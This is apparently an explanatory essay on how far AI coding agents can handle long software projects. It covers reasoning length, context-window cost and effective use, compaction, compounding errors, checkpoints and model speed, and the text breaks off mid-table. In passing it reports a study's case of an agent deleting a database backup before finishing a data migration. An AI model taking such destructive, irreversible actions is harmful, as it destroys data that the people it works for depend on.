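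It is harder to tell how much of this progress comes from longer reasoning. Corrêa and colleagues think that GPT-5's training for problems that require reasoning probably explains its leap over GPT-4.1, which seems right, but the two models also differ in other ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote far more reasoning on the scrambled tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens, and still solved 14 fewer of them. Its results also varied by domain. It solved 44 of 45 tasks in one domain where Scorpion Maidu solved 23, but only 15 of 45 in Sokoban, where Scorpion Maidu solved 22. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes in which one wrong push can leave a box permanently stuck.

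These results refute the claim that language models cannot plan at all. They are weaker evidence about software projects, where the model has no complete list of possible actions and the goal may change halfway through.

### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as a model's reasoning gets longer, and that wrong answers tend to come with longer reasoning than right ones. The second finding doesn't by itself show that extra reasoning does harm, because hard problems take longer and also go wrong more often.

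*The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) scored agents working on SWE-bench issues for overthinking, and found that those with higher scores resolved fewer issues. The same doubt applies here, as an agent may well reason at length because it is stuck.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) gives better evidence that longer reasoning can make models less accurate on some tasks, because its experiments varied how long models reasoned. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high as reasoning grew longer, and the researchers had to construct new tasks to find cases where it fell.

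A more specific weakness is keeping exact track of something that changes at every step. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, gave twelve models puzzles that require a sequence of exact moves. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, solved 78% of the puzzles that needed 10 moves, 34% of those that needed 30, and fewer than 10% of those that needed more than 50. Depending on the model, the success rate fell to 50% at between 19 and 31 moves. On one set of puzzles, models that reasoned in text alone were right 17% to 42% of the time, compared with 76% to 94% for models that could use a program to keep track.

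Guo and colleagues take this as evidence of a limit built into the design of current language models. If so, the limit is not a fixed number of moves. The models that Corrêa and colleagues tested produced several valid plans of more than 200 steps without any tools, and GPT-5 produced one of 1,729 steps. That plan was for moving passengers by lift, a task that repeats much the same few actions, so it may require keeping track of less than a puzzle that shuffles everything at each move. Either way, a coding agent already has tools and should run the program to find out what state the program is in.

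### Which planning errors extra reasoning repairs

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) broke planning into smaller skills. They tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions about formal planning tasks. Each model answered both directly and after step-by-step reasoning, and most also answered with files for notes. Longer reasoning clearly helped with questions about whether an action is possible now and what it would change, but it hardly helped with questions about what can ever be reached from a given state or what every route to the goal must pass through.

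The reminder feature in the to-do application involves both. Before writing the email job, a model has to check that the table the job reads from exists and has the right columns, and a little more thought makes that check more reliable. The model will find it harder to see that any design must know the user's time zone to keep a nine o'clock reminder at nine all year. This claim covers every possible design, and a model can inspect its own design for a long time without arriving at it.

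A further experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests that the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 has more trouble setting up a search than using its result. When they gave the model a complete list of the states it could reach, its accuracy on questions about reachability rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. It did worse with an incomplete list than with none. When it had to write a program to work out the list, accuracy fell to 35.4%, mostly because its code described the problem wrongly. Whenever the program listed the states correctly, the model also answered correctly. Huang and colleagues tested none of the leading commercial models. Larger models may well be better at this, and the results of Gemini 3.1 Pro suggest that the weakness is shrinking.

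*PlanningBench* (2026) adds that plans often fail because their parts do not fit together, even though the model has understood the task. Longer reasoning can fix some of these failures, because a model that rereads its plan may notice that two steps conflict. It can also fix steps in the wrong order, forgotten dependencies and careless calculations. With repeated attempts and revision, a model can fix nearly any error that a test exposes promptly, provided it succeeds at least some of the time.

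More reasoning helps much less when a mistake looks correct to the model. If a model believes that storing reminders in universal time is safe, it can spend another hundred thousand tokens building carefully on that belief. It also cannot deduce which of two behaviours the customer wanted if nobody wrote that down. Among ten independent attempts at the reminder table, one may well store the time zone, but all ten will pass a test suite that never moves the date past the clock change on the last Sunday of October. The developer would gain more from adding a test that does so than from running another ten attempts.

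## Can a longer context window hold a whole project?

On a long project, the reasons for an early decision may have dropped out of the context window by the time a test fails. A window large enough to hold everything would prevent this, but large projects don't fit in current windows. The Python files that CodeMonkeys read for each bug came to about 2.9 million tokens, nearly three times what the leading models can hold. That count doesn't include the project's history of failed approaches, customers' requests and reasons for earlier decisions.

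### What a long context costs

A language model processes text in layers, usually several dozen. In each layer it computes a key and a value, both lists of numbers, for every token. When a new token arrives, an operation called attention compares it with the keys of all earlier tokens and blends their values, giving more weight to closer matches. This lets a column name chosen 300,000 tokens ago affect the line of code the model is writing now.

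Each attention unit makes about *n*²/2 comparisons to read *n* tokens, or 500 billion for a million tokens. A text ten times as long needs a hundred times as many comparisons.

The other cost is memory. The software stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to compute them again, and this store grows with every token. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the dimensions of their models, but Meta published those of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from 2024. It has 80 layers, and each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values per token, each of them 128 numbers long. At 2 bytes per number, one token takes up

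$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 327{,}680 \text{ bytes}$$

where the first 2 counts the key and the value. A million tokens would need about 328 gigabytes, more than twice the 140 or so that the model itself takes up at the same precision. This is the memory for one conversation. The chips also have to read through the whole store to write each new token, so a long context slows the model down.

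Engineers have found ways to shrink the store. DeepSeek-V3, another open-weight model from 2024, keeps a compressed record of 576 numbers for each token in each of its 61 layers, so a million tokens need only about 70 gigabytes. Memory still grows in proportion to the text, so 100 million tokens would take about 7 terabytes even in DeepSeek-V3.

### Paying to reread

If every step adds *k* tokens to the history that an agent rereads, the first step reads *k* tokens, the second 2*k*, and so on. Over *n* steps the agent reads

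$$k + 2k + \dots + nk = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}\,k \approx \frac{n^2 k}{2}$$

If an agent takes 400 steps of 2,000 tokens each and rereads its whole history at every step, it finishes with a history of 800,000 tokens but has read about 160 million. At Claude Fable 5.2's standard price of $8 per million input tokens, that would cost about $1,280.

Caching makes this much cheaper, because the provider reuses the keys and values from the previous step. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for text read from the cache, a fortieth of the standard price, which lowers the bill for the 400 steps to about $38. Cache prices have been falling, and Anthropic had already cut its own to a quarter between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. However, cached text still counts towards the context window.

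Long histories cost more at OpenAI. The company's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists $10 per million input tokens and $1 per million cached ones, but both prices double for any request longer than 272,000 tokens. With caching, the same 400 steps would cost about $320. If the scaffold compacted the history every hundred steps, the agent would stay under the threshold and read about 40 million tokens instead of 160 million, for about $50. With Fable 5.2, the same compaction would save only about $24. The savings from a short history therefore depend a good deal on whose model the developer uses, though these figures exclude the cost of the text the model writes, including the summaries.

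### Windows have stopped growing

The thirtyfold yearly growth that Epoch AI found starts in mid-2023, when GPT-4 had a window of 8,000 tokens, or 32,000 in a larger version. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 2 million in May 2024 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout 10 million in April 2025. Epoch's list of models ends in June 2025. If the longest window had kept growing thirtyfold a year, it would now be nearly 3 billion tokens.

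The leading models are far short of that. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers, lists 1 million tokens for Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's other current models. GPT-6 Astra has 1,050,000, of which OpenAI allows at most 922,000 as input. AI Toolbox, a website about AI products, lists 1,048,576 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Each is about half of what Gemini 1.5 Pro offered two and a half years ago. Companies may have longer windows that they don't sell, but the thirtyfold trend is not a safe basis for planning.

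### How much of the window works?

A model may accept a million tokens and still use most of them poorly. Early tests hid one sentence in a long text and asked a question about it, which a model could often answer by matching words in the question to words in the sentence. NoLiMa, a 2025 test by researchers at Adobe and LMU Munich, removed the shared words. For example, the text might mention that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question would ask who has been to Dresden. GPT-4o answered 99.3% correctly in short texts but only 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, a quarter of its context window.

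Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) found in *Context Rot* that model performance fell as the input grew, though unevenly, even on deliberately simple tasks. Anthropic now uses the same term and warns developers that accuracy and recall get worse as the context fills. Google Cloud's *Long context*, by contrast, advertises retrieval above 99% for Gemini's million-token window. Both companies may be right, since finding one fact is much easier than combining facts from many places.

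Work on a large program requires a model to combine information from many places. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore defines effective context for a particular kind of task, as the longest context at which a model still meets a chosen standard of reliability. A model could have an effective context of 128,000 tokens for looking up a fact and a far shorter one for a change that involves several files. The same work summarises LongCodeU, a 2025 benchmark that tested nine models on eight kinds of task that require understanding long code. The models' context windows ranged from 128,000 to 1 million tokens, but their performance dropped substantially beyond 32,000. They did worst on tasks about how units of code relate to one another, which a model needs to know to see what a design change will break.

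Adding more code to the context can also make a model less accurate. In *RepoReasoner* (2026), models had to predict a program's output from either 10,000 or 30,000 tokens of retrieved code. With the longer context, Qwen-2.5-14B improved from 36.0% to 40.3%, while its code-specialised version fell from 40.4% to 37.8%. Larger models such as GPT-4.1 mini improved slightly, and DeepSeek-R1 got slightly worse. These changes are small, and even 30,000 tokens is a short context.

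All of these results are for older models, and effective context seems to have improved very fast. Epoch estimated the input length at which each model still scored 80% on two long-context benchmarks.

| Model | Released | Context window | Length at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | 2,000,000 | 6,900 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 200,000 | 19,600 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 10,000,000 | 460 |
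| o3 | April 2025 | 200,000 | 126,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 1,000,000 | 877,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that usable context length among top models grew more than 250-fold in nine months. Between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the increase was about 130-fold. Llama 4 Scout had the longest window but by far the shortest usable length, so the advertised figure is a poor guide to quality. The estimates are also noisy. Epoch lists the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro twice, once at 123,000 tokens and once at 14,000. The best models of late 2026 can probably use much of their windows to answer questions about long documents. There is less reason to be confident that they can do so when changing large programs, since neither of the code tests included these models.

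An agent can also fail at a long task for reasons unrelated to the size of its context window. In Vending-Bench, a 2025 simulation by the company Andon Labs, a model runs a vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each step is easy, but a run lasts millions of tokens. Every model had some runs that went wrong because it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck on something irrelevant, and it rarely recovered. Epoch AI notes that some models lost large sums well before their context windows were full. Andon Labs found no clear link between the failures and when the context filled up, so a larger window would probably not have prevented them.

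Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, studied such failures more systematically. They collected over 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, and lengthened the tasks by adding necessary steps. As tasks grew longer, planning errors and memory failures, such as forgetting a condition stated early on, accounted for a larger share of failures. A language model classified the causes, and the researchers checked its classifications against human experts' on only 40 runs, so the exact breakdown is uncertain. None of the tasks was a software project either, but forgotten conditions would be a concern there too.

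### Keeping less in view

Developers already have several ways to work without the full history. The most common is compaction, which Anthropic recommends as the main strategy for long-running agents. Anthropic also lets developers delete old tool results, such as test output the agent has already dealt with.

*CliffCompaction* (2026) points out that repeated compaction can distort or drop more detail with each new summary. If each round kept 95% of the details that mattered, only about 36% would survive twenty rounds. One response is to summarise more selectively. *SWE-MeM* (2026) describes context folding, in which the agent condenses the record of each subtask after finishing it. In the to-do application, the work on the reminder table might shrink to a few lines giving its columns and the reason for storing the time zone.

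An agent that keeps notes in files doesn't have to rely on the chain of summaries, because it can reread the original wording at any time, even in a later session. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) explains that during long repairs, an agent without good memory may repeat searches or make a change that contradicts an earlier one. But notes help only if the agent writes down the right things and keeps them up to date.

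Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, tested a simple kind of note-taking in which the agent could update a task plan and the scaffold showed it the plan again at every step. The smallest of four models solved 25.2% of SWE-bench Verified issues with the plan and 13.6% without it. Without the plan, that model often stopped before editing anything. The two strongest models solved very slightly fewer issues with a plan, but their costs fell by about 30%, mostly because they spent fewer steps rechecking finished work.

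With retrieval, the agent searches the project for relevant files and reads only those. This works well when it is clear what to search for. But the agent has no reason to search for a connection between two parts of the program if there is no sign that one exists, whereas Newman's engineer would remember the connection.

A lead agent can divide the work among sub-agents, each of which reads its part in its own context window and sends back a short report. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand sub-agents. A thousand windows could hold a billion tokens, but no single agent would see more than a thousandth of that. If the sub-agent that designs the reminder table leaves the time zone out of its report, the sub-agent that writes the email job has the same problem as an agent working from a bad summary.

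Training can also teach a model to keep working after its early history no longer fits in its context window. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) recorded Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproducing the results of research papers, a task that takes hours and requires a good deal of programming. The recordings were too long for their own model's window, so the researchers cut them into overlapping pieces, each starting with the task and the notes on the paper. After training on the pieces, the model worked for 733 turns on average, up from 115, and its score on PaperBench, a test of such reproductions, rose from 38.6 to 55.9. Reinforcement learning with gradually longer time limits raised the score to 62.6, still below Claude Sonnet 4.5's 69.8.

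### A longer window or better memory?

Fan and colleagues also directly compared using longer windows with managing the history better. They tested four open-weight models on all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, with windows of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. In one condition, the scaffold kept the full history, and the run ended if the history overflowed the window. In the others, the scaffold used one of four strategies that deleted old tool output, summarised old steps or did both. The figures below average their published results over the four models.

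| Context window | Solved with full history | Solved with managed history |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 10.0% | 45.6% |
| 64,000 | 34.3% | 50.2% |
| 96,000 | 45.2% | 50.7% |
| 128,000 | 48.1% | 50.8% |

With the full history, the agents' success depended heavily on the size of the window, mainly because 79% of runs overflowed the smallest window and 9% overflowed the largest. With a managed history, the agents did almost as well at 64,000 tokens as at 128,000, and better at 64,000 than they did with the full history at 128,000. Managing the history could also cost less. The largest model, Nemotron-3 550B, solved 58.4% of issues at $1.25 each with summaries in the smallest window, and 59.8% at $2.08 each with the full history in the largest.

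In some conditions the agent could retrieve the original text of anything the scaffold had deleted. The models hardly ever did so, and having the option did not improve their results. Deleted details may rarely matter when fixing a single bug. Or the models may have failed to detect that details they needed were gone, which would be a more serious problem on a long project.

In Fan and colleagues' experiment, context management helped mostly by preventing overflow. *AutoCompact* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that it can help even when the whole history fits. The study used Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open-weight model. None of the model's runs on SWE-bench Verified filled its 256,000-token window. It solved 30.4% of the issues with the full history and 28.8% when the scaffold forced a summary at 16,000 tokens.

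Zhang and colleagues then trained the model to decide when to summarise, for instance after finding the cause of a bug and before starting to fix it. It had rarely done this when only instructed to. A stronger model, GPT-5.5-Codex, supervised the practice runs. It corrected summaries that were badly timed or missing details, and steps where the model ignored its summary. After learning from 1,052 such runs, the model solved 32.2% of tasks. Reinforcement learning, with a reward only for solving the task, raised this to 39.6%.

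Most of the improvement came in the last stage, which trained coding and summarising together, so it cannot all be attributed to better summaries. To check that the summaries helped, Zhang and colleagues ran the same trained model but ignored its requests to summarise, and it solved fewer issues. They think old guesses, failed attempts and long tool outputs distract the model from the current state of the work. That fits the tests in which longer inputs lowered accuracy.

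Together, the two experiments are fairly strong evidence that a well-kept short history works at least as well as a long one for fixing bugs. I would be cautious about extending that conclusion to large projects, because a bug fix seldom depends on a decision made thousands of steps earlier.

### A year of experience in the window

Epoch AI has proposed that a model could learn on the job by keeping all its experience in its context, and the proposal has some support. Models already learn from examples in their context, and reasoning models sometimes notice and correct their own mistakes. A model that kept those corrections in its context could avoid repeating the mistakes.

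The price is a serious obstacle. Even in a model that uses as little memory per token as DeepSeek-V3, the keys and values for Epoch's 35 million tokens a year would take up about 2.5 terabytes. At Fable 5.2's price for cached text, reading them would cost $7 a step, or $2,800 for a task of 400 steps. A 20,000-token file of notes would cost $1.60 over the same 400 steps. Falling prices would reduce both costs, but the year of history would still cost 1,750 times as much as the notes.

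Keeping everything in context may not be desirable. Epoch acknowledges that models can give too much weight to earlier mistakes in a long conversation, so users prefer to start a new one. Someone would also have to record the work, and much of what an engineer learns comes from conversations that nobody writes down.

Epoch suggests that a model could review its experience during idle time. This might condense the experience into a learned set of keys and values that holds more than a written summary can. Epoch also expects reinforcement learning on longer tasks to make models more coherent over long contexts. Such training would be slow, since researchers testing a method on tasks that last weeks must wait weeks to find out whether it works.

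Condensing experience in this way is closer to compaction than to keeping a complete record. It is also the more promising version of the proposal, because it addresses both the cost and the distraction. A larger window would still help, since the model could condense less and keep more of the code in its context while it works. But the model would have to judge what to keep, and a year into a project it may not know which of its early decisions will matter.

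## How do small error rates limit long projects?

Even an agent that keeps good notes makes mistakes, and a longer project gives it more chances to make them. In the simplest model of this problem, a project has *n* steps, the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the whole project. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is

$$p^n$$

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will complete 100 steps in a row 37% of the time. It will complete 1,000 in a row about once in 23,000 attempts.

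Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find how many steps an agent can complete with probability *s*:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

At 99% accuracy per step, an agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, that rises to 693 steps, and at 99.99% to almost 7,000. The last improvement would barely show on a short test, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. But for an even chance of completing a large project with 100,000 steps that all have to be right, an agent can make no more than about seven errors per million steps.

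### A half-life measured in human time

Steps are hard to count in software, where one command may change hundreds of files and the next may only list a folder. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, avoids counting them in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a human would need for the task. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

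$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

where *h* is the agent's half-life, the same length as its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The longest task that an agent completes with probability *p* is

$$t_p = h\,\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

which is 0.32 half-lives for 80% reliability and 0.0145, about a seventieth, for 99%. An agent with a half-life of 40 hours, a working week, would be 80% reliable on tasks of up to 13 hours and 99% reliable only up to 35 minutes. It would complete a 500-hour project, roughly three months of one person's work, about once in 5,800 attempts.

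Ord found that his curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. From that, Ord's curve predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, while METR estimated 15 minutes.

The formula does less well on GPT-5. From a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, it predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR estimated 25 minutes, as LessWrong user tdko pointed out. The 95% interval for METR's estimate is 8 to 65 minutes, so the gap could be due to chance. The gap also depends on how one fits the curve. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) refitted METR's original data with different weights and got a steeper curve for GPT-5, which would put the 80% horizon at about 39 minutes if the 50% horizon stayed the same.

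One model is therefore a weak test of the formula, and the test is difficult to repeat on newer models. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable on its current tasks, and METR (2026) reports that its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depends heavily on how METR detects and treats certain attempts. Older models provide stronger evidence against the formula because they deviate from it in the same direction. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant half-life would make them only about three times shorter.

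### Does the risk fall as an agent gets further?

This pattern persuaded Ord to change his mind. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a second number, *k*, to the formula:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

When *k* is 1, this is the original half-life. When it is below 1, the chance of failing in the next minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated *k* to be below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. The table applies each value to a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes.

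| *k* | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a task ten times the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant half-life) | 44 minutes | 2 minutes | 0.1% |
| 0.6 (typical AI model) | 21 minutes | 7 seconds | 6% |
| 0.37 (humans) | 6 minutes | under 1 second | 20% |

A lower *k* raises the predicted success rate on long projects and lowers it on short tasks. The figures in the 99% column are only rough estimates. Ord calls such horizons "deeply uncertain" and notes that METR's curve, which fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, puts the 99% horizon twenty times higher.

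The curve could also have this shape because some tasks are harder than others that take a human just as long, as Ord had mentioned in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose that an agent has a half-life of 20 hours on half of all tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. It completes 93% of the easier two-hour tasks and 6% of the harder ones, so its overall success rate at that length is about 50%. Its 80% horizon is 21 minutes, whereas a single two-hour half-life would give 39 minutes. The combined curve makes the risk of failure appear to change during a task, even though it is constant within each one.

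METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon and never solved another third, which fits this mixture much better than a single half-life. If each run had been a coin toss, all six runs would have given the same result on only about 3% of tasks. The pattern extends beyond GPT-5. Zhao cites a count by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs had the same result throughout, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent.

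Zhao also proves that a curve like Hamilton's can't show whether the risk of failure changes during a task, because mixtures of constant half-lives can produce exactly the same curve. Repeated runs of the same task provide some evidence. In METR's data, Zhao found no sign that the risk declines during a task, and for the five strongest models in the original release, including GPT-5, the runs suggest that it rises. That conclusion assumes that the first hour of a long task is no harder than a one-hour task.

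Which explanation is right matters a good deal for planning a project. If the risk really fell as work went on, an agent that succeeded in the first month would be quite likely to succeed in the second. If tasks merely differ, success in the first month mainly shows that the agent could do that month's kind of work.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Zhao tested the assumption about early steps on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using chains of calculations in which each step needs the previous result. The model got all 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain was 24 steps long, but in only 573 when the same steps were the first half of a 48-step chain. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The drop was larger for a second model, gpt-oss-20b, between chains of 48 and 96 steps. These results show that *p* can depend on the length of the whole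 job, although the tests used arithmetic exercises rather than agent tasks.

Sinha and colleagues found that the error rate can also depend on how the job has gone so far. They gave models a dictionary of common five-letter words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. The prompt contained the plan and all the knowledge they needed, so the models only had to carry out the steps. Qwen3-32B, answering without deliberation, was almost perfect on the first step, but fewer than half of its runs were still error-free after 15 steps.

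To find out why, the researchers edited the record of the models' earlier answers. When the record was correct, the largest models they tested were still nearly perfect at the hundredth turn. The more wrong answers the researchers put into the record, the worse the models did on the next turn, and larger models were no more resistant to this. Because the models are trained to continue text in the most likely way, a history full of errors may lead them to produce another.

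Qwen3 models that deliberated before each answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Deliberation also let models complete far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If its error rate was constant, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 10,000 steps. This is good evidence that extra inference compute reduces execution errors, though Sinha and colleagues caution that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

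In software, errors in the code matter as well as errors in the conversation. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to separate the damage these errors do from ordinary compounding. If an agent makes each of four repairs 80% of the time when it starts from clean code, it should complete all four 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). If it completes all four only 10% of the time, compounding alone cannot explain the shortfall. The paper defines the horizon residual as the natural logarithm of the expected rate divided by the observed rate, which is about 1.4 in this example. A residual of zero would mean that compounding fully explained the agent's success rate on the long task.

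ChainSWE is a benchmark of 304 bugs arranged in 100 chains. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Both figures are success rates per bug, so the drop isn't just the effect of multiplying more probabilities together. Nearly half of the later failures (318 of 663) were on bugs that the same systems could fix when they started from correct code.

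SWE-Milestone, which covers 98 larger pieces of work in seven projects, shows a similar gap. Agents scored about 80% or more when they attempted each piece separately, but the best score for continuous work was 38%. Peng and colleagues point out that some of this gap may be ordinary compounding of errors, because nobody has yet used the separate scores to predict the score for continuous work.

Small errors limit long projects partly because agents do not always notice that something has gone wrong. Wang and colleagues describe an agent whose command failed for lack of permission. The agent kept issuing commands that relied on the change the failed command was meant to make.

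### What tests and checkpoints change

So far the arithmetic has assumed that no one repairs a mistake. Developers usually test each part of a program as they finish it and save a version they can return to. Suppose that an agent does the same, going back to the last saved version whenever the tests fail. If it gets a stage right with probability *q* on each attempt, and the tests let through a fraction *f* of wrong attempts, the chance that a stage is right when the agent moves on equals the limit on repeated attempts at a single task:

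$$\frac{q}{q+(1-q)f}$$

The chance for the whole project is this number multiplied by itself once for every stage. With *q* at 80%, the results are:

| Stages | No tests | Tests miss 10% of wrong attempts | Tests miss 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 78% | 98% |
| 100 | 2 in 10 billion | 8% | 78% |

In a hundred-stage project, better tests turn almost certain failure into probable success, even with the same AI model. They add little work, since the agent needs only about 1.2 attempts per stage. If the agent's only test were a perfect one at the end of a ten-stage project, it would have to do the whole project about nine times on average, which would take more money and time.

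Restarting from a checkpoint can also reduce errors in later steps. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, the model's error rate returned to roughly that of a short chain. But someone has to know that the result at the checkpoint is correct, and a saved version of the code does not protect everything. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that deleted a database backup before it had finished moving the data.

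The table is also optimistic because it uses the same 80% chance of success for every retry. METR's split suggests that the chance is zero on some stages. If only one stage in a hundred were like this, 63% of hundred-stage projects would contain at least one such stage. Good tests would at least stop the agent there, and an engineer could take over.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) shows how effective checking can be over a long task. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. An agent that made one error in a thousand moves would have essentially no chance of completing it.

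MAKER gave each move to a fresh call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Each call received the overall strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and nothing else, so there was no long history to distract it. The system repeated the call until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability *p* and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

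$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

At an error rate of one in a thousand, a lead of two votes would give a 35% chance of completing all the moves correctly, and a lead of three would give a 99.9% chance. MAKER used a lead of three and made no mistakes. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so at this error rate a puzzle a thousand times as long would need a lead of about four.

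The formula assumes that errors are independent, but they weren't entirely. One move took 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason. Meyerson and colleagues reduced such cases by discarding any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. They also found that small steps were essential, because when one call makes several moves before a vote, two calls are less likely to agree exactly, and the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call.

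MAKER shows that very long work does not require a low error rate per step, provided that something corrects the errors promptly. It is much weaker evidence about planning, because the researchers supplied the strategy, every move had one correct answer, and the division into steps was obvious from the start. They describe their experiment as a test of execution and leave discovering plans to future work, apart from a preliminary trial on multiplying large numbers.

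### When the wrong decision passes every test

Voting helps only when the right answer is more likely than the wrong one. If a model has a 40% chance of choosing the better of two designs, requiring a three-vote lead lowers that chance to 23%. In the to-do application, most programmers' first idea is to store reminders in universal time. If a model has the same tendency, the wrong table would probably win the vote by a wide margin.

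Tests also miss this mistake if the agent writes them with the same misunderstanding, because the wrong design passes them all. In that case *f* is 1, and the checkpoint formula reduces to the original *q*. A project that depends on five such decisions, each with a 95% chance of being right, succeeds at most 77% of the time, even if the agent makes no other mistakes.

Checkpoints can make the mistake harder to find. Peng and colleagues warn that a long task may start to fail at a later stage than the one where the problem began. When the October test finally fails, the agent would naturally return to the last version that passed and rewrite the email job, but that version already contains the wrong table. To repair the fault, the agent has to go back past every checkpoint since the table was made, even though the work at each one passed its tests.

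## Can faster models and teams of agents shorten a long project?

A company can use inference compute to shorten a project by paying for the same model to write faster or by running many agents at once. A faster model is just as likely to choose the wrong database table, but the team would find out sooner. How much time either approach saves depends on how much of the project has to happen in sequence.

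### What sets a model's writing speed

A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are stored in the memory of the chips that run it. To write one token, the chips have to read the weights and the stored keys and values of the conversation so far. Moving this data out of memory usually takes longer than calculating with it, so the amount of data largely determines how fast the model writes.

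The weights of Llama 3.1 70B take up 140 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, can read about 3.35 terabytes a second from its memory, so eight H100s that split the model between them can read 26.8 terabytes a second. Writing each token requires reading all the weights once, which limits the model to about 191 tokens a second for a user with a short prompt. Real systems are slower, partly because the chips have to exchange results at every layer.

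Providers seldom give one user a whole machine, because a single pass through the weights can produce the next token for many users at once. Only the weights can be shared like this, since each user's conversation has its own keys and values. With *W* for the size of the weights, *C* for the size of one user's store, *N* for the number of users and *B* for the memory speed, each user gets at best

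$$\frac{B}{W + NC}$$

tokens a second, and the machine as a whole produces *N* times as many.

A context of 100,000 tokens takes up about 33 gigabytes of memory in this model. A user with that much context and the machine to themselves gets 155 tokens a second. If ten such users share the machine, each gets 57, but together they get 573. The machine costs the same to run either way, so a user who wants 2.7 times the speed pays about 3.7 times as much per token.

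Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2 is a better deal than that, at up to 2.5 times the speed for twice the price. Providers can gain speed in other ways besides serving fewer users at a time. For example, a small model can draft several tokens that the large model then checks in a single pass. Many newer models also use only part of their weights for each token.

Generating tokens at a given speed costs more when the context is long. If Llama 3.1 70B could take a million tokens, one user with a full window would get 57 tokens a second from all eight chips, the same speed as each of the ten users with 100,000 tokens. Compacting the context therefore makes an agent faster as well as cheaper.

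### Waiting that a faster model cannot remove

Programmers wait for more than the model. They wait for builds, which turn source code into a program that runs, for tests, and for other people's answers. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect on the whole project. If the model's own work takes up a share *f* of the time, and the model becomes *s* times as fast, the project becomes faster by a factor of

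$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Suppose a model spends seven weeks of a ten-week project reading and writing, and the other three weeks go to builds, tests and waiting for people. Even an infinitely fast model would leave those three weeks, so the project could be at most about 3.3 times faster.

| Speed of the model | Project length | Length if the team also halves the waits |
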